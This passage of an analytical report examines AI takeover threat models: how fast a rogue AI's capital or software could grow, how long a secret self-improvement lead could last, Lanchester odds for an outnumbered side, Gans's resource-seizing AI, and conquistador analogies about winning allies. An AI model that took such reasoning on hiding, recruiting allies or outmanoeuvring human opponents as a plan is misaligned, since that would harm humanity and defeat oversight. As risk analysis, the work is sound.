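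*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy with free labour and factories running as they do now would double in 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computers hardly changes this, because a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be 2.1 years. After allowing for harder mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, Binder gets 1.2 years with factories staffed day and night, or nine months if they never stopped. People would consume some of the output, though, and he estimates that an economy reinvesting half of what it makes would double every 20 months.

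Binder then considers how engineers could redesign production around cheap robot labour. They could leave out the offices and driver's cabs, run every plant more like the best ones, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment, because it does almost all of its work after the economy has grown so large that its contribution is negligible. Some old methods would become useful again, since a steel mill in 1947 employed more workers but needed less machinery. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's central estimate for such an economy is a doubling time of four to eight months. He doesn't think existing or past methods would allow much faster growth.

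The table shows the time to parity at each of these growth rates, using the parity formula and assuming the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. These times are original calculations. They assume the AI controls all of its own capital and has the right mix of industries from the start.

| How the AI's capital grows | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Parity from $1 trillion | Parity from $1 billion |
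|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, day and night, roughly half of output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 21 years | 44 years |
| Current methods, day and night, everything reinvested | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 11 years | 23 years |
| Current methods, no downtime, everything reinvested | 0.95 | 9 months | 6.5 years | 14 years |
| Redesigned production, lower estimate | 1.0 | 8 months | 6 years | 13 years |
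| Redesigned production, upper estimate | 2.0 | 4 months | 3 years | 6.5 years |
| Davidson's monthly doubling | 8.3 | 1 month | 9 months | 19 months |

Even Binder's fastest estimate takes years to produce what Davidson's company needs in months.

### Bottlenecks

Today's economy could not start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived, because it makes too few of the machines that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition industry by industry, holding people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy output grows more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder finds that energy output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again.

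A small automated sector inside a large economy would face less of a shortage because it could buy what it needed. In a simple model by Binder, if investors put 0.1% of American GDP (roughly $30 billion) into self-copying factories each year, the factories would match the existing economy in about twelve years. The parity formula gives a similar answer. If the existing economy's capital is worth three times its annual output and the factories double every 14 months, a single year's investment would catch up in about 13 years, and investing again every year would shorten that by less than a year. Raising the investment to 13% of GDP cuts Binder's figure only to about five years.

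Raw materials other than oil would slow growth less than many people expect. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect. But Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the oil reserves. Before allowing for construction delays, he estimates that an economy running on solar power and batteries would double about every year and a half, and one running on nuclear power slightly faster.

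A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the hardest step with current technology, although probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but a sector's share of output is a poor guide to how long a chip factory takes to build and get working, especially if one of its suppliers has no competitor.

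Construction time would be a severe limit on monthly doubling. Suppose that a set of machines makes r times its own value in new machines each year, and that every new machine takes τ years to enter service. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r·e^(−gτ)

If the economy doubles monthly and machines take three months to enter service, the economy grows eightfold before they start working. The machines would then have to make about 67 times their own value every year, compared with about eight times if there were no delay. Binder's figures for American industry with free labour are between 0.6 and 1.4 times. The same three-month delay matters much less when the economy takes a year to double, so Binder's results still hold with realistic construction times, but Davidson's nine doublings might not.

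Energy also limits growth. A solar panel has to generate as much energy as went into making it before it can power the making of another. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this payback time to set an upper bound on growth. For an economy that ran on solar panels to double every month, the payback time would have to be under 44 days, even if nothing else needed energy.

Smaller machines might avoid some of this. An engineer who commented on the series estimated that machines a fifth of the usual size would double in about five weeks, since many processes run faster at smaller scales. The engineer called this analysis much cruder than Binder's. The estimate is a reason not to treat four months as a physical limit, but it is weak support for a forecast.

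People might also remain necessary for some tasks. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This argument works for the economy as a whole, but it is weaker for an AI acting against people's wishes. An automated sector as large as today's world economy would still need one in 20 of today's workers, or about 180 million people, to be willing to work for it.

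### Economists who expect little acceleration

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. At that pace, AI would have no noticeable effect on anyone's share of the world's resources. Binder objects that the laureate in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level. If his description is fair, this is a serious problem, because AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

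The two sides are partly measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and robots, while economists usually forecast GDP, which values output at market prices. If robots became very cheap, their number could rise enormously while their contribution to GDP rose much less. Binder's measure is better for a contest over power, because an army's strength depends on how many drones it has, whatever they cost.

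The main disagreement is over whether AI will automate nearly all physical work. Binder accepts that if it doesn't, the slow forecasts may be right. If it does, he thinks they are too low by a factor of about ten, because neither the supply of materials nor construction time would hold growth to a few per cent. That conditional conclusion seems sound. Several other estimates also give a doubling time of about a year, but they too assume full automation, so their agreement is no evidence that it will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he likewise thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

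### Whose resources would be growing

Binder's growth rates describe an entire automated economy, which people could own. If human firms owned the robots and could direct them, an industrial explosion would raise humanity's growth rate along with the AI's. If both sides doubled every year, the excess growth rate would be zero and the AI would never reach parity. The table's assumption of 3% growth for everyone else therefore favors the AI, because it means that one party has self-copying factories for years while nobody else builds any.

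An AI using production methods available to everyone would need a head start to overtake humanity. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same reasoning, an AI that began with $1 trillion against $400 trillion would need its rivals to stop growing for 8.6 years to catch up, and one that began with $1 billion would need 18.6 years. If capital doubled every month, it would take 8.6 and 18.6 months instead.

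Rivals who began later but had equally good AI would grow as fast as the AI system. The system could keep gaining on them only if its methods stayed better than theirs, which would depend on how quickly its software improved and how soon other developers could copy it.

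## Whether AI could speed up its own improvement enough, and keep the gain to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether an AI could improve its own software faster and faster, and whether it could keep the results from other developers. "Foom" is their slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

### UberTool and the local explosion

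Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools can be used to improve one another, as when a lathe makes the parts for a more accurate lathe. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that do this unusually well. It plans to keep its improvements private and use them to make further improvements, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

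Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become radically more productive even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, its progress will be spread over many firms, and no single firm will get far ahead.

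Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. Engelbart's tools gave people better screens and documents but didn't change their brains. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would use its gains to improve the ability that had produced them. Yudkowsky used the word "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this, together with the way early wins help produce later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. On this view the explosion could be local, because the first project with a strong loop might be too far ahead to catch before the second one started.

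Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this suggests. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. For example, leaks and shared standards keep competitors close together, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices lets one of them get far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including an AI's ability to take over poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be, and in 2008 there were no AI systems doing AI research that they could measure.

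### When a feedback loop speeds up

Even an AI that did all of its own research might improve more and more slowly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show how with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months.

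If the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster. Because the workforce doubles each time, this happens whenever the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Let S be the level of the software and C the cumulative research. Then S is proportional to C^r. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, C grows at a rate proportional to S. Combining the two gives

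dS/dt ∝ C^(r − 1) · S ∝ S^(2 − 1/r)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), which rises with S only if r is greater than 1. Growth is steady when r equals 1 and slows without stopping when r is less than 1.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes four months. These calculations are original and assume that r stays constant.

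| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 214 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 25 months |
| 1.4 | 82% | 19 months |
| 2.4 | 67% | 12 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, which takes about two years at r = 1.2 and nearly 18 years at r = 0.7. But a fizzle can still be fast at first. After 25 months, the software with r = 0.7 would be about 15 times better. Eth and Davidson also consider a case where the first doubling takes only one month. Software with r = 0.7 then still improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025, including the gains from extra hardware.

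At r = 1.2 the equation predicts infinitely good software after about 37 months, so r must fall at some point. There is a limit to what any given set of chips can do, and r would be zero at that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit is just above human ability. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 30, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore have cut the computation needed for training about a hundredfold. That is less than seven doublings of efficiency, although the possible reduction grows as training runs get bigger.

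### How large r might be

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of an algorithm's efficiency with the growth of the effort that went into it. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI. The most relevant are for image recognition, with a median estimate of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In the table, the low end of that range corresponds to eight years and the high end to one year.

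Epoch's central estimates of r in other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because they allow for improvements that the efficiency figures miss, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r. These allowances are the least certain part of the estimate. Without them, the evidence somewhat favours acceleration but doesn't rule out progress fizzling out.

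Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get an r of 1, right on the border. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple every year. Both inputs are rough. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would give an r of about 2.1 in the same calculation. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Leaving out the agents' work would understate research effort and so overstate r.

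### Chips and experiments

Researchers made most of the progress behind these estimates while their supply of computing power was growing fast. An AI trying to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth to help it. AI research depends heavily on experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

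A simple extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort equals thinking^a × experiments^(1 − a), where a is the weight on thinking. If the volume of experiments stays fixed, progress accelerates only when a·r is greater than 1. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, and software with an r of 1.4 would fizzle. (This is an original derivation, and it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some missing experiments.)

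Eth and Davidson reply that the same chips could run more useful experiments as more efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs. AI researchers could also find bugs before starting an experiment and stop it once the answer is clear. Small experiments may be enough for some questions, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a small test may reveal little about a vastly larger system. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how far researchers' labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

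They also discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances work best in very large training runs. In the most extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without enough chips to exploit them, so progress on fixed hardware would stop however skilled the researchers were. But this pattern may have arisen because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms suited to large runs. If chips were scarce, they might look for different algorithms.

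Acceleration could also stop because AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose that training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, then falls no further until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples by picking the low-hanging fruit.

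METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the problem, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. This is a single contest in which improvements are unusually hard to find, but a system trying to redesign itself would also run out of easy improvements.

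### How strong the loop was in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. The company had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress, so the speed of research had changed much less than the share that Claude led.

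Cunningham and colleagues ask how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if one extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be getting stronger.

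The 9% could easily be too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and research depends on more than their labour. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February, thought a similar survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Counting merged code doesn't rely on opinion, but it has other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

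The 9% is also an average, but acceleration depends on the value of the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of the people who wrote the paper call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, whose models succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The models were 80% reliable only on research tasks of up to about 15 minutes, whereas coding benchmark scores imply that a recent model could do tasks of about four hours with the same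 reliability. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but it is hard to explain a 16-fold gap by that difference alone.

He also points out that OpenAI's researchers were each using 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as in 2025. Engineers were shipping about seven times as much code, but each researcher was running only 1.6 times as many experiments.

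Much of Naam's disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues may be about which of these numbers measures research. If a 16-point rise in ECI had made research 1.6 times as productive instead of four times, the loop would need to be about five times stronger under the economists' formula. This is only an illustration, because the 1.6 comes from a different company and period. The number of experiments is probably the better measure, but it misses any improvement in their quality.

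Newer evidence shows AI speeding up research more than these figures suggest. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It saw no convincing evidence that major bottlenecks would arise in the next year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure.

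This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. METR is independent of Anthropic and had access to confidential data and unreleased models, but it studied only one company and measured progress with that company's version of the ECI. The finding also fits badly with an earlier Anthropic estimate, which Naam quotes. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, the company thought doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Staff using its best internal model now report being 12 times as productive, only three times the earlier figure, yet the pace has nearly doubled.

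Faster progress is different from progress that keeps accelerating by itself. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for about 38% of the current pace. If the loop had settled at that strength, each unit of progress would be producing 0.38 of a further unit, and it would need to produce at least one for progress to keep accelerating by itself. This report's own rough calculation ignores delays, which could push the answer either way, and does not cover next year's models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can occur without crossing it.

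Even a loop that crossed it might improve only a narrow set of abilities. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and algorithm design. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such work is more likely in the near term than one that makes AI better at everything. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise. Simulations would not fix this, because the AI researchers could not judge success at a task they did not yet understand.

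That argument is strong for running a steel mill or commanding an army, where much of the necessary experience has never been written down. It is weaker if automated researchers invent a system that learns on the job from a few examples, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues mention such an invention as one way a narrow acceleration could become broad.

### How long leads last

So far no developer has kept the best AI to itself for long. Epoch AI has counted 17 changes of lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, a four-month lead makes a developer's software only about 1.4 times as efficient as its follower's.

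These figures support Hanson's side of the debate. He thought the first to farm and the first to industrialize gained a smaller advantage over their rivals than the first life on Earth did, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. AI developers share suppliers and technical standards, publish some of their research, and hire one another's staff. Selling access to a model also lets rivals study its answers.

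But, as with Davidson's two countries, the same lead in time would give a much bigger advantage if progress accelerated. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and the same r, but one is four months behind, and software takes four months to double the first time. When the leader completes that first doubling, its software is twice as good as the follower's. By the end of the tenth doubling, it is about six times as good if r = 1.2, but only 4% better if r = 0.7, because by then software improves so little in four months. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that developers with small differences in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

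Secrecy could make the lead longer as well as more valuable. Rivals cannot study the answers of a model that its developer never releases. If AI does the research, fewer people will understand the methods and be able to take them to another firm. Some of this may already be happening. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are internal, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A count of leaders based on released models would miss such systems, so seven weeks may be a poor guide to how long a hidden lead could last.

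That secrecy would cost the developer revenue, though. Revenue and investment buy the chips for the next generation of models, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that even small delays in deploying models would slow this down. A firm that sold nothing would have to persuade investors to keep funding a model they could not see in use. Rivals could also steal the model or rediscover its methods, especially if their own AI researchers were nearly as good.

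An AI's own developer would be another obstacle to keeping the gains for itself. When Anthropic's software improves, Anthropic's staff get the better software too. METR found that people were still in charge of the research and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. Naam notes that Anthropic's own data showed no case of AI completing a research task autonomously. To gain a lead over its developer, an AI would have to do important research that the staff did not see or could not understand. But METR expects fully autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon, which would make this easier.

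### Humans with comparable AI

If several companies and governments have AI systems about as good as the one seeking power, and can direct them, those systems are part of the older power. They can look for stolen copies, repair vulnerable software and design better factories for their owners. Comparing one advanced AI with eight billion unaided people would therefore leave out its most likely opponents.

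How well human-directed AI can check a rogue AI depends on chips as well as software. Suppose the rogue controls a tenth of the world's AI computing power and people direct the rest. If all the software is equally good, human-directed AI does nine times as much thinking as the rogue, so the rogue would need software nine times as good to match it. With 1% of the computing power, it would need software 99 times as good.

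At r = 1.2, a developer with a four-month lead would be about six times ahead after ten doublings. A rogue AI with that lead and a tenth of its rival's chips would still be outmatched, but if r stayed at 1.2, it would be nine times ahead only two and a half months later. This calculation overstates the AI's progress, because it assumes that the AI would improve as fast with a tenth of its rival's chips as with an equal number. If r were below 1, the advantage would shrink instead, and a four-month lead would never be enough.

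Having many developers therefore protects humanity well against slow or moderately fast progress, but much less against an accelerating loop of self-improvement that stays secret for a year. The protection also depends on the other systems doing what people ask. Developers use similar methods, so a fault that made one AI seek power could also be present in rival systems, in which case having several of them would protect humanity less than it seems to.

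### What a thousandfold software gain would change

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that automated research could make AI a thousand times more capable in a year. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers are lower, with the pace of progress increasing by a factor of two to 20. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. In the r model, fitting these into a year requires an r of about 2.4 if the first doubling takes four months, or an r of 1 if it takes one month.

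Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when better abilities are worth as much to AI research as twice as many copies. With a thousandfold gain, the nearly 5 million human-level copies that Colossus 2 might host would become nearly 5 billion on the same chips, or about one for every person of working age.

More thinking would not give the AI any more chips, electricity, money or factories, so it would bring the AI no closer to parity with humanity. A thousand times as much thinking also would not get a thousand times as much done. At OpenAI, tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, a thousandfold rise in tokens would come with about twice as many experiments. Twofold may be far too low, because OpenAI's figures don't come from a controlled trial and better thinking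 is worth more than additional thinking of the same quality. But work that depends on laboratories or construction will hit similar limits.

The gain would also make the AI harder to find. If all of it went into reducing the compute needed to run each copy, the 5 million copies that would need all of Colossus 2 today would fit on about 470 chips and draw less than a megawatt. Cutting off the largest data centres would then no longer be enough to stop the AI, even though humanity would own as many power stations as before.

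## Whether intelligence can make up for a lack of resources

An AI with $1 trillion of productive capital would face humans who hold about 400 times as much. The argument from resources depends on this gap being too wide for intelligence to close. The effectiveness multiplier is how many times more an AI achieves with a unit of resources than its human opponents do. If $1 million of drones under an AI's command did as much damage as $10 million of drones under human command, the multiplier would be ten. The multiplier needed to make up for the AI's lack of resources depends on the kind of contest, and for a party outnumbered 400 to 1, plausible values range from a few dozen to 160,000.

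### What it takes to win at 400 to 1

The best-known mathematics of outnumbered forces comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer of the early 20th century. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that each of them destroys per unit of time. Then

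dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. Its sign therefore never changes, so the side with the larger term wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because extra units add firepower and also give the enemy more targets. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) states that an army facing twice its own numbers must be more than four times as effective to win. An army outnumbered 400 to 1 must be more than 400², or 160,000, times as effective.

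Under the linear law, a force's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, so a side outnumbered 400 to 1 can draw level by being 400 times as effective. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes this as a series of one-on-one duels, in which the larger side's surplus soldiers can only wait their turn. The linear law also fits artillery firing blindly into an area, because a larger force packed into the same area takes more hits. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

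The smaller side can improve its odds by fighting parts of the larger side one at a time. In MacKay's example, reds outnumber greens two to one, but each green is three times as effective. The reds win if everyone fights at once. If the greens can fight half of the reds and then the other half, they win with nearly 60% of their force left. Splitting the larger side into N equal groups and fighting them in turn divides the required effectiveness multiplier by N.

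Real battles don't follow either law closely. MacKay reports that the square law fits the 1943 tank battle at Kursk rather poorly, and that D. S. Hartley's analysis of many battles suggests a formula in which strength grows as numbers raised to the power of 0.7. The table applies each rule to a side outnumbered 400 to 1. The multipliers are original calculations.

| How the two sides meet | Multiplier needed |
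|---|---|
| Aimed fire, with everyone fighting at once | 160,000 |
| Aimed fire, with the larger side arriving in 20 equal groups | 8,000 |
| Duels or blind fire | 400 |
| Hartley's formula | About 66 |

The last figure is the least reliable, since few of the battles behind such formulas were nearly as lopsided as 400 to 1. But MacKay gives another reason to doubt that a small, vastly superior force would face the full square law. Its units would find targets everywhere, while most of the larger force could not fire at them. In his equations for this case, a smaller side with a multiplier of 4,000 destroys more than 99% of its opponents by the time it has lost half its own units.

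Numbers matter much less in some contests, because one success decides the outcome. If each attempt to break into a computer network has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Resources still help the defender. If the defender cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the attacker would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success, although software may be able to make that many easily. The same arithmetic works against an AI that has to stay hidden. If each of its secret acts carries a 1% risk of exposure, it has a 63% chance of being exposed within 100 acts.

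### Climbing from the weak to the strong

Lanchester's equations assume two armies already in the field, so they leave out how the smaller side gets the resources to build its army. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that starts with nothing and has to acquire the resources it needs to gain power. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's standard example of a harmless-sounding goal whose pursuit could use up every resource.

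Gans, an economist, uses a "jungle" model, in which each person has a level of strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI begins at strength 0 and can become stronger by spending resources. It keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's resources exceed what it must spend to become strong enough to take them. If that is true at every level, the AI ends up with everything.

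But the AI has to rob people in order, from weakest to strongest. It can take each step only if it has already taken enough from weaker people, so overpowering its first victims must require almost no resources. This could stop it, as an original example shows. Suppose the strong are also rich, so that the weakest fraction y of people hold a fraction y² of the world's resources, and becoming strong enough to rob them takes a fraction 0.1y. Taking over the world would use 10% of its resources and yield all of them. But the weakest 5% of people hold only 0.25% of the resources, while becoming strong enough to rob them takes 0.5%. The AI can't get started unless it finds the missing 0.25% somewhere else, which is $1 trillion out of $400 trillion.

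Gans assumes that nobody can form a coalition. That removes one of humanity's main strengths. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster, for example, can call the police, who are much stronger than she is. The assumption also removes one of the AI's best options, finding human allies.

Gans also argues that an AI might choose not to accumulate power. He assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that becoming more powerful requires one whose goal is to accumulate power. This new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want its resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it does better to leave the power-seeking AI switched off. It faces the same control problem with its successor that humans face with it. It could still switch on AIs that do research, because these would have no power to take anything from it.

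Gans considers two ways around this. First, the paperclip AI might design a successor whose goal was to hand over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the successor could never be certain it had finished, so it would resist being switched off and keep gathering power. Second, a single AI might improve itself while keeping its original goals, in which case his reassuring result would no longer hold. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether that is possible, though the whole argument depends on it. An AI that could make itself stronger by running more copies on more chips would not need a successor with different goals. Even if the AI declined to build something more powerful, its developers might.

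### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses three conquests from the early 16th century as its historical evidence.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer Peru in 1530. In 1532, with 168 men, he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an Inca army of tens of thousands was nearby, and he entered the Inca capital a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He took the rich city-state of Malacca with little more than 1,000 men.

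Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He attributes much of their success to strategy and diplomacy. The invaders had practised on other peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. On his account, conquest consists mostly of convincing people to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. He concludes that an AI with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning could take over from a tiny starting share if circumstances were mildly favourable.

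Some of Kokotajlo's numbers look too high. He has said that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of Tenochtitlán's troops, which would mean the city had half a million warriors. *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Gardiner in an undergraduate history journal, gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 people for the whole city. If a quarter of them could fight, the city's fighters outnumbered the Spaniards by 75 or 100 to 1. The ratio was higher for the empire as a whole, since the surrounding valley alone had 1 million to 2.6 million people, but many of them ended up fighting for Cortés.

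Kokotajlo himself says that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, even during the war against the Aztecs. If the other 2% were 500 Spaniards, the army had 25,000 soldiers, so the side that took Tenochtitlán was not vastly outnumbered. MacKay shows that under the square law, a mixed force's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its total numbers. If each Spaniard was worth ten local soldiers, then by this report's own calculation, adding 24,500 allies would have made the army nearly 300 times as strong as the Spaniards were alone. Tripling the Spaniards' effectiveness would have made them only three times as strong, so the alliances mattered far more than better weapons could have.

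Gardiner explains why the Spanish could find allies. The Aztecs left local rulers in place and relied on fear to keep tribute coming in. This took little effort, but it gave subject cities no reason to stay loyal once the Aztecs looked beatable. The Aztecs had also repeatedly failed to conquer Tlaxcala, a hostile city-state about 100 kilometres to the east. Tlaxcala could not threaten the Aztecs until their allies started to defect, and Gardiner argues that Spanish weapons and European disease caused the defections. Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, was on an island and had to import food and drinking water, so an enemy that controlled the lake and its causeways could starve it.

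Kokotajlo's critics argue that disease mostly explains the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his chosen heir and leaving two of the emperor's other sons to fight a civil war. By some estimates, between 60% and 90% of the population died. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even a 90% loss would only have cut the odds against the invaders from perhaps 10,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1. The critics answer that a society that has lost 90% of its people and most of its leaders is far more than 90% weaker, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. The critics seem right about Peru. Kokotajlo accepted for a while that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. The concession was sensible, and his argument would still matter with it, because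 wars and civil wars are common.

Support from home is a smaller problem for Kokotajlo's case. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but far less than their full strength. He accepts that speaking for a distant king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. The invaders also brought ships, steel and horses that they could not have produced themselves. An AI could use human technology in the same way, but only if it could get hold of the machines.

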